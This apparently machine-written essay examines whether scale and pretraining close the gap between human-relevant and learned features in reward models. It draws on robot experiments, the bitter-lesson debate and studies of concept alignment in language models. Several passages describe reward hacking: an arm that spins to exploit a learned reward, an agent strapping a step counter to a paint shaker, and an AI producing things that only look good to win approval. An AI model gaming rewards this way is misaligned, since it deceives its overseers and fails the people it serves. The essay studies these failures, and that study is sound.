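# Whether scale and pretraining remove the mismatch between human and machine features in reward learning

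## Reward functions, features and how they can mismatch

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer uses people's judgements to estimate how good a behaviour is. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to a situation, a robot's movement or a written answer, with higher numbers for better ones. A policy, the robot controller or language model that acts, then learns by trial and error to obtain high numbers. This training does not reward the policy for respecting anything the reward function leaves out.

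Researchers learn rewards from people because rewards written by hand tend to go wrong in ways their writers did not foresee. A common example is a cleaning robot rewarded for collecting as much dust as possible. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, point out that the robot's best policy is to dump the dust back out and sweep it up again. Nobody can write such a rule for a poem or a piece of advice, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model is trained on human judgements like these to give a response or behaviour a numerical score.

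A reward model can agree with people on nearly every example and still base its scores on the wrong features. A feature is any property of a response or situation that can raise or lower its score. Some features are human-relevant, meaning that people, on reflection, think they affect how good an outcome is. Others are shortcuts, which predict the training labels but aren't what people care about. The length of an answer is often one. Some researchers expect reward models to rely less on shortcuts as models and datasets grow, because large models already represent human concepts before they are trained on preferences. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the usual reference for the general idea. Others point out that strong reward models still use shortcuts and fail on unfamiliar inputs.

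### Two ways to build a reward function

The older way starts from a list. A designer writes down the features that ought to matter, each as a measurement, and takes their weighted sum as the reward:

r(x) = w · f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x)

Here x is the situation, f(x) is the list of k measurements and w is the list of weights. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives such measurements for a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee near a laptop. One is the height of the gripper above the table. Another is tilt, which is one minus the upward component of the gripper's axis, so an upright cup scores zero. The laptop feature is 0.3 metres minus the horizontal distance between gripper and laptop, or zero if they are farther apart than that, so it grows as the coffee gets closer to the laptop. The program scores a whole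 movement by adding up the rewards at each moment. Human input sets only the weights, and three or four weights can be estimated from a little input. Anyone can also tell from the learned weights what the robot will avoid.

Newer methods learn the features instead of relying on a person to list them. A neural network takes in raw inputs such as joint positions, images or text, and training determines both which features the network computes and how it weighs them. The training data are usually preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same prompt, or two movements, with a label for the one a person preferred.

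To get from choices to scores, both approaches commonly rely on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that people choose the better option more often the larger its lead:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two options with equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward function until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs,

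loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when they tie, and 2.13 when the rejected response scores 2 higher.

This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. For a weighted sum, that difference is w · (f(A) − f(B)), so a feature with the same value in A and B drops out, and the pair provides no information about its weight. If two features always differ together, the data determine their joint contribution but not their individual weights. A reward that puts all the weight on the shortcut can then fit as well as one that puts it all on the human-relevant feature. Networks have the same ambiguity, spread over far more features.

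To score written answers, developers start with a pretrained model, a large network trained on text or images before any preference data, and adapt it to output a single number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives code in which the prompt and the answer go through the language model together. At the last token (a word or fragment of a word), the model's hidden state is a list of numbers that summarises what it has read, and one new linear layer turns that list into the score. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a common variant that uses a small network instead of the linear layer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) describes the same standard recipe, in which the pretrained network is also trained further on the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Most developers make only one pass over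 those pairs, because more passes risk overfitting.

The score is r = u · h + b, where h is the hidden state, u the weights of the new layer and b a constant that cancels in every comparison. This is still a weighted sum, but the entries of h, often thousands of them, replace the designer's three or four measurements, and no one chose these entries. "Scale" can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the amount of pretraining data or the amount of preference data. The first two mainly affect what h contains, and the third affects how training weighs and reshapes it.

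### Judging through one representation, learning through another

Bobu, Peng and their co-authors formalise the possible mismatch in a way that covers both kinds of reward function. A person receives only partial observations of the world, o_H, represents the part that matters for the task as φ_H(o_H), and judges using a reward defined on that representation, r_H(φ_H(o_H)). The machine has its own observations o_R, such as joint angles, camera images or text, and its own representation φ_R(o_R), which may be a designer's list of features, a hidden state or the raw input. It fits a reward r_θ on top of φ_R.

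In reward learning, a representation mismatch is a difference between the features people use to judge behaviour and the features the reward model uses to score it. When a person prefers one movement to another, the choice is evidence about r_H as a function of φ_H, but the learning algorithm uses it as evidence about r_θ as a function of φ_R. If everything in φ_H is easy to recover from φ_R, this need not cause problems. Otherwise, the algorithm still returns whichever reward best explains the choices in terms of φ_R, and a policy that maximises this reward may do something the person never wanted.

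Bobu, Peng and colleagues also propose a measure of how well two representations agree:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

The sum is over situations. F is a linear map, so the first term measures how closely a simple readout can reconstruct the person's features from the machine's. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes size because extra dimensions can introduce spurious correlations. A large pretrained model may do well on the first term and badly on the second, since its hidden state may contain everything people care about along with a great deal else. The measure doesn't include the reward weights, so two reward models that use the same hidden state get the same ψ even if one scores by the laptop and the other by the length of the path.

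The paper concludes that we should not expect human and robot representations to align naturally, partly because robotics lacks varied data. It grants that very large datasets have worked impressively well in language and vision, the fields where the optimism about scale originated. The paper's formalism applies readily to language models, but its pessimistic conclusion needs a separate argument there.

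### Missing features and unused features

The coffee arm shows two quite different ways to end up with the wrong reward.

Suppose first that the designer left out closeness to the laptop. Bobu, Wiggert and their co-authors tested this case on a real arm. The arm's features were tilt and height above the table, but the true objective ignored tilt and penalised height and closeness to the laptop equally, with weights of 10. No weights on tilt and height can express "keep away from the laptop", however many judgements the algorithm receives. Learning from those judgements is worse than ignoring them. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) explains that if a person pushes the arm aside to protect the laptop, a robot without the relevant feature will attribute the push to another feature. Designers'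 lists usually fail by omitting a feature, and the cure is to add it. In the experiment, a person did this by guiding the arm outward from above the laptop several times, which gave the program sequences of positions in which closeness to the laptop steadily falls.

A network could replace the list, taking in the positions of every joint and object, 27 numbers in all. The laptop's position is among them, so the network can compute the distance to it. But a movement that skirts the laptop also fits "keep the cup upright" or "prefer curved paths", and the network may learn either of those instead. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues trained such a network on up to ten demonstrations, with the known features supplied as well. It learned roughly where the laptop was but traded closeness off badly against height. Its error did not fall consistently as demonstrations were added, whereas the reward with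 the hand-taught feature kept improving. The feature was present in the input, but the network did not use it properly. The experiment is weak evidence about scale, since the network had two layers and no pretraining and learned from demonstrations instead of preference pairs. The researchers allow that much more data might fix the problem.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found both faults when learning rewards from preference pairs in simulated robot tasks. They generated the preference labels from a known true reward so they could check the learned one against it. In a task where a robot arm feeds a patient, the reward network received the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Nearly all the training movements approached from the front, and the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference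 instead of a smaller distance. It would therefore give a higher reward to a spoon behind the patient's head than to one in the mouth. In a separate comparison on the same task, the researchers hid the food from the reward model. The policy's success rate dropped from 97% to 4%, with the spoon reaching the mouth but the food not. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food either, so the learned reward caused the failure.

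Hand-written feature lists tend to omit features and neural networks tend to neglect them, but either kind of reward model can fail in the other way. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied a robot arm carrying coffee whose feature list was complete. The list included distance to the laptop and distance to the person, along with distances to irrelevant objects such as an apple and a fork. People demonstrating a task cannot attend to everything at once, so their demonstrations may give little information about a listed feature, and the robot then learns the wrong weight for it. The paper's method treats the weights on neglected features as unknown and asks preference questions about them. In simulation, this improved on standard questioning by up to 30.8% when questions were few.

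Lourenço and co-authors describe a subtler case, in which the feature exists but measures the wrong object. If a vase stood on the laptop throughout training, a learned "laptop" feature may track the vase instead, and no one will notice until someone separates the two.

A short list of features makes it easier to notice that a feature is missing, because a person's correction will fit poorly if none of the listed features can account for it. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, note that with a highly expressive representation, some hypothesis can explain almost any single judgement, so a missing feature may go unnoticed.

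### Availability, use and survival

The claim that scale removes the mismatch is really three claims, and evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

A human-relevant feature is available if a simple readout can recover it from the model's internal activity. It is not enough for the input to contain the information needed to compute the feature. In another of their tasks, in which an arm scratches an itch, Tien and colleagues gave the reward network all the positions and forces that define a proper scratch. Neither more preference data nor a larger network produced a working reward. Performance rose sharply once they supplied a ready-made feature indicating whether the robot had scratched. Pretraining might well supply such higher-level features without a designer, and this is where the case for scale looks most promising.

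A reward model uses a feature if changing that feature changes the score. The direct test is a counterfactual pair, two responses that differ only in that feature, such as two movements of the cup that match except that one passes 10 centimetres from the laptop and the other 40. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs cannot replace this test, because a shortcut that predicts the training labels usually predicts the held-out ones too. In Nikulkov's experiments, the accuracy of standard reward models rose from 83.9% to 93.5% as the underlying language model grew from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Either better use of the features people care about or better use of shortcuts would produce that rise.

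When a policy is optimised against a reward model's score, it moves towards whatever scores highest. This drives it out of distribution, to inputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. The learned score that the policy maximises is called the proxy reward, and the reference score that stands for what people want is called the gold reward. Overoptimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls.

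Tien and co-authors trained a reward model on preferences for a task where a simulated arm must reach a target. The model predicted 96.6% of held-out preferences correctly. The policy trained on it reached the target 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward, even though it scored much higher on the learned reward (45.0 against 3.4). It had learned to fold the arm and spin, because faster joint movement went with slightly higher reward in the training data, which contained no spinning nearly that fast. In other experiments, reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on fewer preference pairs. All of these networks were small, and making them larger did not reliably improve the policies, but none were pretrained.

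## The argument that scale makes hand-chosen features unnecessary

The optimism about scale draws on Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use ever more computation end up far ahead of methods that build in what people know.

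### What Sutton claimed

Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of positions. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had worked on programs that drew on human understanding of the game. Sutton sees the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Vision is the case closest to reward features. Early systems looked for edges or for SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. Modern networks learn their own features, and Sutton says their designers build in only convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image) and certain invariances.

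Sutton explains the pattern by the falling cost of computation. A researcher planning a project of a few years treats the available computation as fixed, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to improve the system. The knowledge helps at first, but later it complicates the system, and a simpler method that can use more computation performs better. Sutton therefore advises researchers to build in only the methods by which a system discovers things, chiefly search and learning. In his notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak summarizes this advice as letting the algorithms discover the representations.

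Sutton argues that learned systems eventually outperform hand-built ones, but he does not say when or how good they will get. He grants that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, though he thinks they tend to in practice. He also does not discuss where a system's goal comes from. In chess the rules determine who won, and in speech recognition there is a fact about which words the speaker said.

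### The argument for rewards, premise by premise

Carried over to reward learning, the lesson becomes an argument with five premises. The second, fourth and fifth are the claims about availability, use and survival:

1. As computation grows, systems that learn their own features overtake systems built on features that designers chose. The record of past fields bears on this, as do new comparisons at growing budgets.
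2. The human-relevant features are available in a large enough pretrained model. Readouts fitted to models of different sizes would test this.
3. The labels on preference pairs reflect what people care about, and the errors in them average out. Careful second judgements of the same pairs would expose errors that all lean one way.
4. Training on those labels makes the reward model use these features more than shortcuts, and scale strengthens this. Counterfactual pairs test it.
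5. That use survives when a policy is optimised against the score. A gold reward, measured as the optimisation proceeds, tests it.

If all five hold, nobody needs to choose reward features by hand, and the representation mismatch fades as models and datasets grow.

Sutton's history supports only the premise that learned features come to outperform hand-chosen ones. That premise would support the weaker conclusion that a large reward model will outperform any list of features a designer could write, but such a model can still score responses by their length.

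His explanation also fits some kinds of scale better than others. Cheaper computation makes it easier to add parameters and pretrain on more text, but it does not make people's time cheaper, so preference data grows more slowly unless other models write the labels.

### Who has applied the lesson to rewards

The plan to learn a reward from people and then optimise it is older than Sutton's essay. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposed it as a way to build agents that act on their users' intentions. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024), a workshop paper from Google DeepMind, explicitly linked it to the bitter lesson. Mathewson wants researchers to stop writing reward functions by hand, because an agent that works in many environments would need a new function for each.

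Mathewson's examples show how much handwork went into some famous successes. For the game Dota 2, OpenAI's team rewarded a weighted sum of game signals, with weights that experts chose. This reward has the same form, w · f(x), as the one for the coffee-carrying arm. When the team rewarded only winning and losing, training was about ten times slower and stalled for a while in the middle. Sony's researchers first rewarded their agent in the racing game Gran Turismo for progress around the track. The agent could collect plenty of reward by following a fast opponent at a safe distance, so they added a reward for overtaking.

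Mathewson proposes collecting massive datasets of human preferences and learning the reward from them. People would no longer write the reward function, but they would still provide the judgments. He expects rewards to keep coming from humans, and he warns that people disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves from one day to the next. As evidence that his approach works, he lists systems such as language models trained on human rankings. Those systems show that a learned reward can improve a policy, but not which features the reward uses.

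Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that the next generation of agents will learn mostly from their own experience and rely less on human data. For rewards, they propose a neural network that selects and combines measurements from the world according to the user's goal. If the goal is to get fitter, the measurements might be heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken, and the user's reported satisfaction would adjust the network over time. Because the reward in this plan does not come from human text, citing Sutton does not support the premise that pretrained models already hold the right features.

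The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) objects in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a capable agent would raise the measurements without improving anyone's fitness. It could strap the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise without end. These are thought experiments, but they have the same structure as the case of the reaching arm that learned to spin.

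### Deep Blue's 8,000 features

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen disputes Sutton's account of the chess match and sees Deep Blue as a hybrid of search and chess knowledge. At its peak, Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions per second, but it also evaluated each position with roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge. One feature gave a rook about half the value of an open file when the pawn blocking its file could capture an enemy pawn, and this mattered greatly in the second game against Kasparov. The team had found many such features by having experts analyse games that earlier versions lost.

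Later programs support Sutton. DeepMind's AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, Go and shogi but no hand-made features, and it surpassed the best human players by playing against itself. Nielsen accepts this, but replies that knowing what "ultimately" works doesn't tell people what to do for the next five or ten years. He admits he has no evidence, but guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the hardware of 1997. Someone building a reward model today faces the same uncertainty, because hand-chosen features may help at the present scale even if they become useless at some future one.

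Physicists have also argued that some built-in assumptions remain useful. Kyle Cranmer, whose essay on Sutton is called *The Bittersweet Lesson*, works on lattice field theory, which simulates particle physics on a grid. He calls some of its problems nearly hopeless for standard deep learning but solvable once the known symmetries are built into the network. A symmetry is a change to the input, such as a rotation, that should leave the answer unchanged or change it in a known way. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Nielsen quotes both.

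Rezende's criterion favours the optimists about reward learning, because what people value is very hard to express mathematically. Even in physics, built-in structure may not give an advantage. Breso-Pla, Greif and colleagues compared a network with particle-physics symmetries in its architecture to one that relied on large-scale pretraining. On three difficult analysis tasks, the two performed about equally well, as far as the researchers could tell given the size of the fine-tuning datasets.

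Reward learning has a few assumptions that resemble symmetries. For example, padding an answer with repetition should not raise its score. A designer can state that rule even if they can't list everything that makes an answer good, so Rezende's criterion does not count against building it in.

### Winning at chess and agreeing with labels

Deep Blue's feature for rooks on half-open files was a guess about how to win. AlphaZero could do without such guesses because the result of each game showed whether its evaluations were right. Human-relevant features in a reward, however, are part of the goal itself. A chess program loses nothing by ignoring rooks on half-open files if it still wins. But a reward model that ignores whether an answer is true has missed an important part of the goal, and if it still predicts the labels, nothing in its training reveals this.

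Because a reward model is trained to agree with its labels, it learns the labellers' consistent mistakes too. Suppose that 60% of labellers prefer a fluent wrong answer to a plain correct one. A perfect predictor of labels then scores the wrong answer higher, and a hundred times as many labels from the same people would only establish that preference more firmly. Scale makes the reward model better at predicting labels, which is slightly different from judging which answer is better.

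Chess has another advantage once a policy starts to optimise, because the rules still determine the correct result of each game when self-play leads to positions that no person has ever reached. When a policy trained on a learned reward goes out of distribution, its only feedback is the reward model's extrapolation from the preference pairs it was trained on.

The contrast is less clean than this suggests, because even a game's objective takes some work, as Mathewson shows. AlphaGo's programmers had to choose one set of scoring rules, because the usual sets give different results in rare cases. In Dota the correct objective was available, but the team mostly trained on an approximate one because the agent learned faster from it.

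A more serious difficulty for the disanalogy is that speech and vision systems also learned from human labels and still benefited from scale. People who transcribe speech seldom mishear it in a consistent direction, so learning to match their transcripts is nearly the same as learning to recognise the words. How much the disanalogy matters for a reward model therefore depends on how much people's quick labels differ from those they would give on reflection. The difference is probably small when they compare two summaries of a short article, but could be large when they compare two long programs they have no time to run.

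### Whether human text supplies the missing knowledge

Optimists reply that labels don't have to specify the whole goal, because pretraining has already exposed the model to an immense amount of human writing about fairness, kindness, danger and honesty. On this view, preference training only has to direct the model to knowledge it already has. Quintin Pope argues more generally, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, that training on human-written text makes AI systems more like humans.

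Matthew Barnett gave the version that provoked the most debate in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He was addressing researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group long pessimistic about controlling advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI co-founder, had used a story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* to show how hard it is to state a goal. A man tries to save his mother from a burning building with a machine that makes the outcomes he chooses more likely. He asks for her to be farther from the building's centre, and the machine may do exactly that by throwing her out of the building.

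Barnett separated three things that an AI might have: an understanding of human values, a function that anyone can query for the value of an outcome, and a motive to act on those values. He agreed that MIRI never expected the understanding to be the hard part, but claimed that its researchers did expect the queryable function to be hard and that GPT-4 had come close to supplying one. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant by an instruction. He argued that people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use the reply as a "human value function" about as reliable as an ordinary person, which is in effect a reward model.

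No one in this exchange defends hand-chosen features. Barnett argues that because human values are complex, an AI must learn them from data. He quotes a MIRI research agenda that compares the task to recognising cats, which no one can do with hand-written rules either.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting a goal into the AI's preferences, and wrote that better prediction helps with that only as much as smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. In Byrnes's example of the distinction, an onlooker can learn exactly what a man queuing for ice cream wants without wanting to join the queue. Byrnes makes a partial exception for language models, because pretraining on human text leads them to behave like the people who wrote it.

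This reply is about agents and has less force against a reward model, which needs no motives because developers use only its score. Barnett describes a function that gives good verdicts on request, which is what reward learning needs.

The objection from Nate Soares, also of MIRI, does apply to reward models. He argued that the hard part of specifying values is singling out concepts that stay worth pursuing under strong optimisation, and that human-level answers to ethical dilemmas do not achieve this. He recalled an old thought experiment of Yudkowsky's in which an AI is unsure whether its objective is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up to, so it builds something that looks good to people but isn't. They rate it highly, and the AI concludes that its objective is the thumbs-up. A reward model trained on ratings has the same ambiguity, and ordinary answers will not show which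 of the two it has learned.

Barnett thought Soares underrated GPT-4's grasp of moral nuance and asked him to name something that people could do and models would not manage by 2028. Soares predicted that a model trained only on data up to 1990 would not think of instructing a superintelligence indirectly, by pointing it at what people would want after reflection. He added that this was only loosely related to the question, and the two never settled on a test. A year later Barnett still held to his argument but regretted his careless wording. His evidence was GPT-4's conduct in ordinary use, where no policy was searching for answers that the model would wrongly approve. This supports the premise that the features are available, but it is little evidence of whether they remain reliable when a policy is optimised against them.

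Another participant doubted that a queryable model was much progress, since a short program could just as well phone a stranger and ask what is good. The reply was that a stranger lacks the context and is far too slow to consult on every decision. This is a fair answer for training a policy, which may need millions of scores, but it does not show that the model's judgments are right.

According to another comment in the discussion, as a model's picture of the world improves, every concept in it becomes easier to pick out, including the ones nobody wants as a goal. A better picture need not make the intended concept easier to pick out relative to its rivals, which is what matters. In a reward model, the pretraining that makes "true" easy to read from the hidden state does the same for "sounds true to a hurried labeller", and the labels may fit the second concept better.

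## Whether pretrained models represent the concepts people use

Barnett's argument about GPT-4 assumes that pretraining has already given a large model the features people use to make judgements. Most of the direct evidence concerns how people and networks group animals, tools, vehicles and food, rather than ethics. Psychologists can't observe a person's concepts directly, so they infer them from judgements of similarity. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recommend the same method for language models, whose internal workings are also hard to interpret.

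### Comparing a person's concepts with a network's

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one that differs most from the other two. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives a cat, a dog and a candelabra as an easy case. Picking the candelabra implies that the person finds the cat and dog more similar to each other than either is to the candelabra. The answer is much less obvious for a knife, a table and a candelabra. To run the task on a network, researchers take the list of numbers it computes for each object at some layer and measure how closely each pair of lists points in the same direction (their cosine similarity). If the results are 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.2 for cat and candelabra and 0.3 for dog and candelabra, the network's odd one out is the candelabra. Its accuracy is the share of triplets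 on which it agrees with a person, and random guessing scores 33%. The main collection of human choices, THINGS, covers 1,854 everyday objects, and people disagree about them often enough that even a perfect predictor could reach only about 67%.

Representational similarity analysis compares all the similarities at once. Suppose people rate the similarity of cat and dog at 0.9, cat and candelabra at 0.1, and dog and candelabra at 0.2. The network above has different numbers for these pairs (0.8, 0.2 and 0.3) but ranks them in the same order, so the rank correlation between the two sets is 1. A network with 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 reverses the order, so its rank correlation is −1. The same calculation works for thousands of objects. Because it doesn't require matching individual numbers inside the two systems, it can compare a network with a brain scan or a survey.

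A network can contain a feature that people use and still do badly on both tests. Raw similarity depends on every number in the hidden state, so a feature that matters a great deal to people may be swamped by others. Muttenthaler and co-authors therefore also fitted a linear map W to people's choices and then scored the network on objects that they had left out of the fitting. The fit uses a three-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

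P(cat and dog are the closest pair) = exp S(cat, dog) / (exp S(cat, dog) + exp S(cat, candelabra) + exp S(dog, candelabra))

The similarity is S(cat, dog) = (Wx₁) · (Wx₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the network's vectors for the two animals and W is the fitted matrix. Fitting W comes closer to testing availability, because W acts much like the linear readout in Bobu and Peng's measure of agreement. A reward model's last layer also reweights the hidden state, so accuracy after fitting matters more for reward learning than raw accuracy.

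### Evidence that the structure is human-like

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements on the 1,854 objects from language models and from multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They then gave each object a value on 66 dimensions, fitted so that the similarities between objects reproduced the models' choices. The dimensions were interpretable, and the objects clustered by meaning much as they do for people. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses an equivalent set of 66 dimensions fitted to 4.7 million human choices, including "red", "round" and "animal-related". Du and colleagues also found that the models' dimensions aligned strongly with activity in brain regions such as those specialised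 for faces, bodies and places. They describe the models' representations as fundamentally similar to people's but not identical.

Their data are answers to prompts, which show that the models can sort objects much as people do, but not where the dimensions are in the hidden state, which a reward model uses. One of the models, ChatGPT-3.5, had also had instruction and preference training, so its results can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

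Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, avoided both problems by examining the internal activity of base models, which have only been pretrained. They showed a model examples of descriptions paired with words, then gave it a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it supply the word. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, produced exactly the right word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24. To check that the model wasn't just copying, they included an example that paired the description being tested with a wrong label, such as a random string. The model repeated the wrong label when this was the only example, but shifted to the right word as correct examples of other concepts were added.

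The researchers then used the model's hidden state for each description to predict several kinds of human judgement. For pairs of words that people had rated for similarity, the correlation with the ratings was 0.78, against 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. The hidden states also sorted the THINGS objects into categories such as animals and food with 90.6% accuracy. They did less well on the odd-one-out task, where they matched people's choices on 52.4% of triplets, against 43.5% for FastText. That is a little over half the distance from guessing to the 67.7% ceiling.

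Xu and co-authors also predicted ratings on scales such as how fast or how large an animal is. A cheetah should come near the top for speed and in the middle for size. This is closer to what a reward model does than grouping objects is, because a reward model has to place answers on a scale of accuracy or politeness. The predictions correlated with human ratings above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and scale, with a median of 0.82. The correlation was lowest for the age of clothing.

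The hidden states did worst where people had relied on colour or texture, and the researchers note that people blind from birth also differ from sighted people in what they know about colour. Xu, Peng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from about 4,400 word concepts in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Text seems to be a poor source of information about how things look and feel, and a better one for everything else. This weakness should matter less for rewards on written answers, where few of the relevant features are visual.

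Earlier work was less encouraging. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used two tasks, listing features and judging triplets, to estimate how 30 concepts relate to one another. The two tasks gave similar structures for people but not for the models. A human-like result on one task is therefore weaker evidence about a model than it would be about a person. Xu and colleagues partly answer this worry, since the hidden states of the models they studied predicted several kinds of judgement and kept nearly the same structure when the examples in the prompt changed.

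### What size adds

If larger models represent concepts in a more human way, comparing models of different sizes should show it. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) tested 32 language models with up to 9 billion parameters on 2,539 word triplets, where the task is to pick which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. The human answer was the majority choice of at least 17 raters. The average rater agreed with that majority 82% of the time, and guessing would agree 50% of the time. The researchers scored each model twice, once from the similarities between its internal representations and once from its answers to a prompt.

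The internal scores barely depended on size. Among models with pretraining only, the best had just 450 million parameters, and it matched the average rater's 82%. The answers depended on size a great deal, as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models illustrate:

| Parameters | Internal, pretraining only | Internal, after instruction tuning | Answers, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 66% | 80% | 44% |
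| 1.5 billion | 67% | 78% | 57% |
| 3 billion | 67% | 79% | 70% |
| 7 billion | 66% | 79% | 79% |

The smallest model's answers were no better than guessing, although the human answer could be recovered from its hidden states four times in five. Few of its answers were invalid, so formatting errors don't explain the gap. The hidden-state scores come from each model's best-performing layer, which inflates them slightly.

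Small models can represent more knowledge than their answers show. A reward model reads the hidden state directly instead of generating an answer, so it may have access to knowledge that a small model's answers leave out. Even quite small models seem to be large enough to represent simple word meanings. This supports the claim that the features are available, but it also limits what further growth can add, at least for concepts like these.

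The scores hide some systematic disagreements between people and models. Asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat", most people choose "meow", while all the pretrained models favour "rat". Either answer is reasonable, depending on the kind of similarity meant. The models were also poor predictors of how divided people were, since the margin between the two similarities correlated with human agreement at less than 0.4 regardless of model size.

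A larger survey found a slightly stronger link with model size. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave 77 open models, from 100 million to 42 billion parameters, 35,000 triplets each, drawn from 128 THINGS objects. They built a map of the objects from each model's answers, rotated and rescaled it to fit the human map, and measured how much of the human map it explained. This score had a correlation of 0.45 with parameter count and 0.33 with the number of pretraining tokens. When they put all the model properties into one regression, instruction tuning was the strongest predictor, followed at a distance by layer width and the length of text a model can take in. Parameter count explained nothing further.

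That last result doesn't show that enlarging a model has no effect, because the regression links wider layers to an improvement, and widening layers is one of the main ways to enlarge a model. The data are also correlational, as Studdiford and colleagues say, and no one trained matched models that differ in a single property.

A base model may do badly on a prompted test because it has not been trained to follow instructions, rather than because it lacks the relevant concepts. Linhardt and colleagues' internal scores avoid this confound, and they still rose by 10 to 20 percentage points after instruction tuning for the Qwen and Minitron families. They hardly changed for Meta's Llama models, which were already near the human level. In the few families for which Studdiford and co-authors could test checkpoints from successive stages of training, alignment also tended to rise after direct preference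 optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training on human judgements can therefore change the representation itself, as well as select among the features already in it.

Two other comparisons in the survey make the test look easy. Several open models with much lower benchmark scores had a more human-like map than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and FastText scored notably high despite being tiny. If statistics about which words occur together recover much of how people group lions, banjos and cars, this kind of agreement can't show much about what else the largest models have learned. But FastText fell well behind in Xu and colleagues' experiments, so the result depends on the objects and the measure.

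Muttenthaler and colleagues compared vision networks of many architectures and sizes, most of them trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Size had almost no effect on how often a network agreed with people's odd-one-out choices, although bigger networks classified the photographs better. The training objective had a clear effect. Methods that learn by telling an image apart from other images gave more human-like similarities than related methods without that contrast, even though the methods without it classified ImageNet better. Varied training data also helped. After the linear fit, networks trained on images with captions, or on a very large labelled collection, agreed with people 60 to 61.5% of the time.

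These networks had covered about four fifths of the distance from guessing to the ceiling, but they had stopped improving. Networks trained on 6.6 billion captioned images scored about the same as those trained on 400 million. *VICE* (2022), a method that learns object dimensions directly from people's choices, scored higher, at about 64%. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that more images would not close the gap and that the networks would need some additional kind of supervision. Their networks date from 2022 or earlier, so the plateau may not hold for current ones. The question matters in practice for robot rewards learned from camera images, which start from networks of this kind.

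A linear map learned on THINGS also improved agreement with people on two other sets of images, which people had arranged on a screen by similarity. Much of the mismatch therefore came from how these networks weighted their features. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* extends this approach by learning a map x′ = Wx + b from a network's representations to the space of human similarity judgements.

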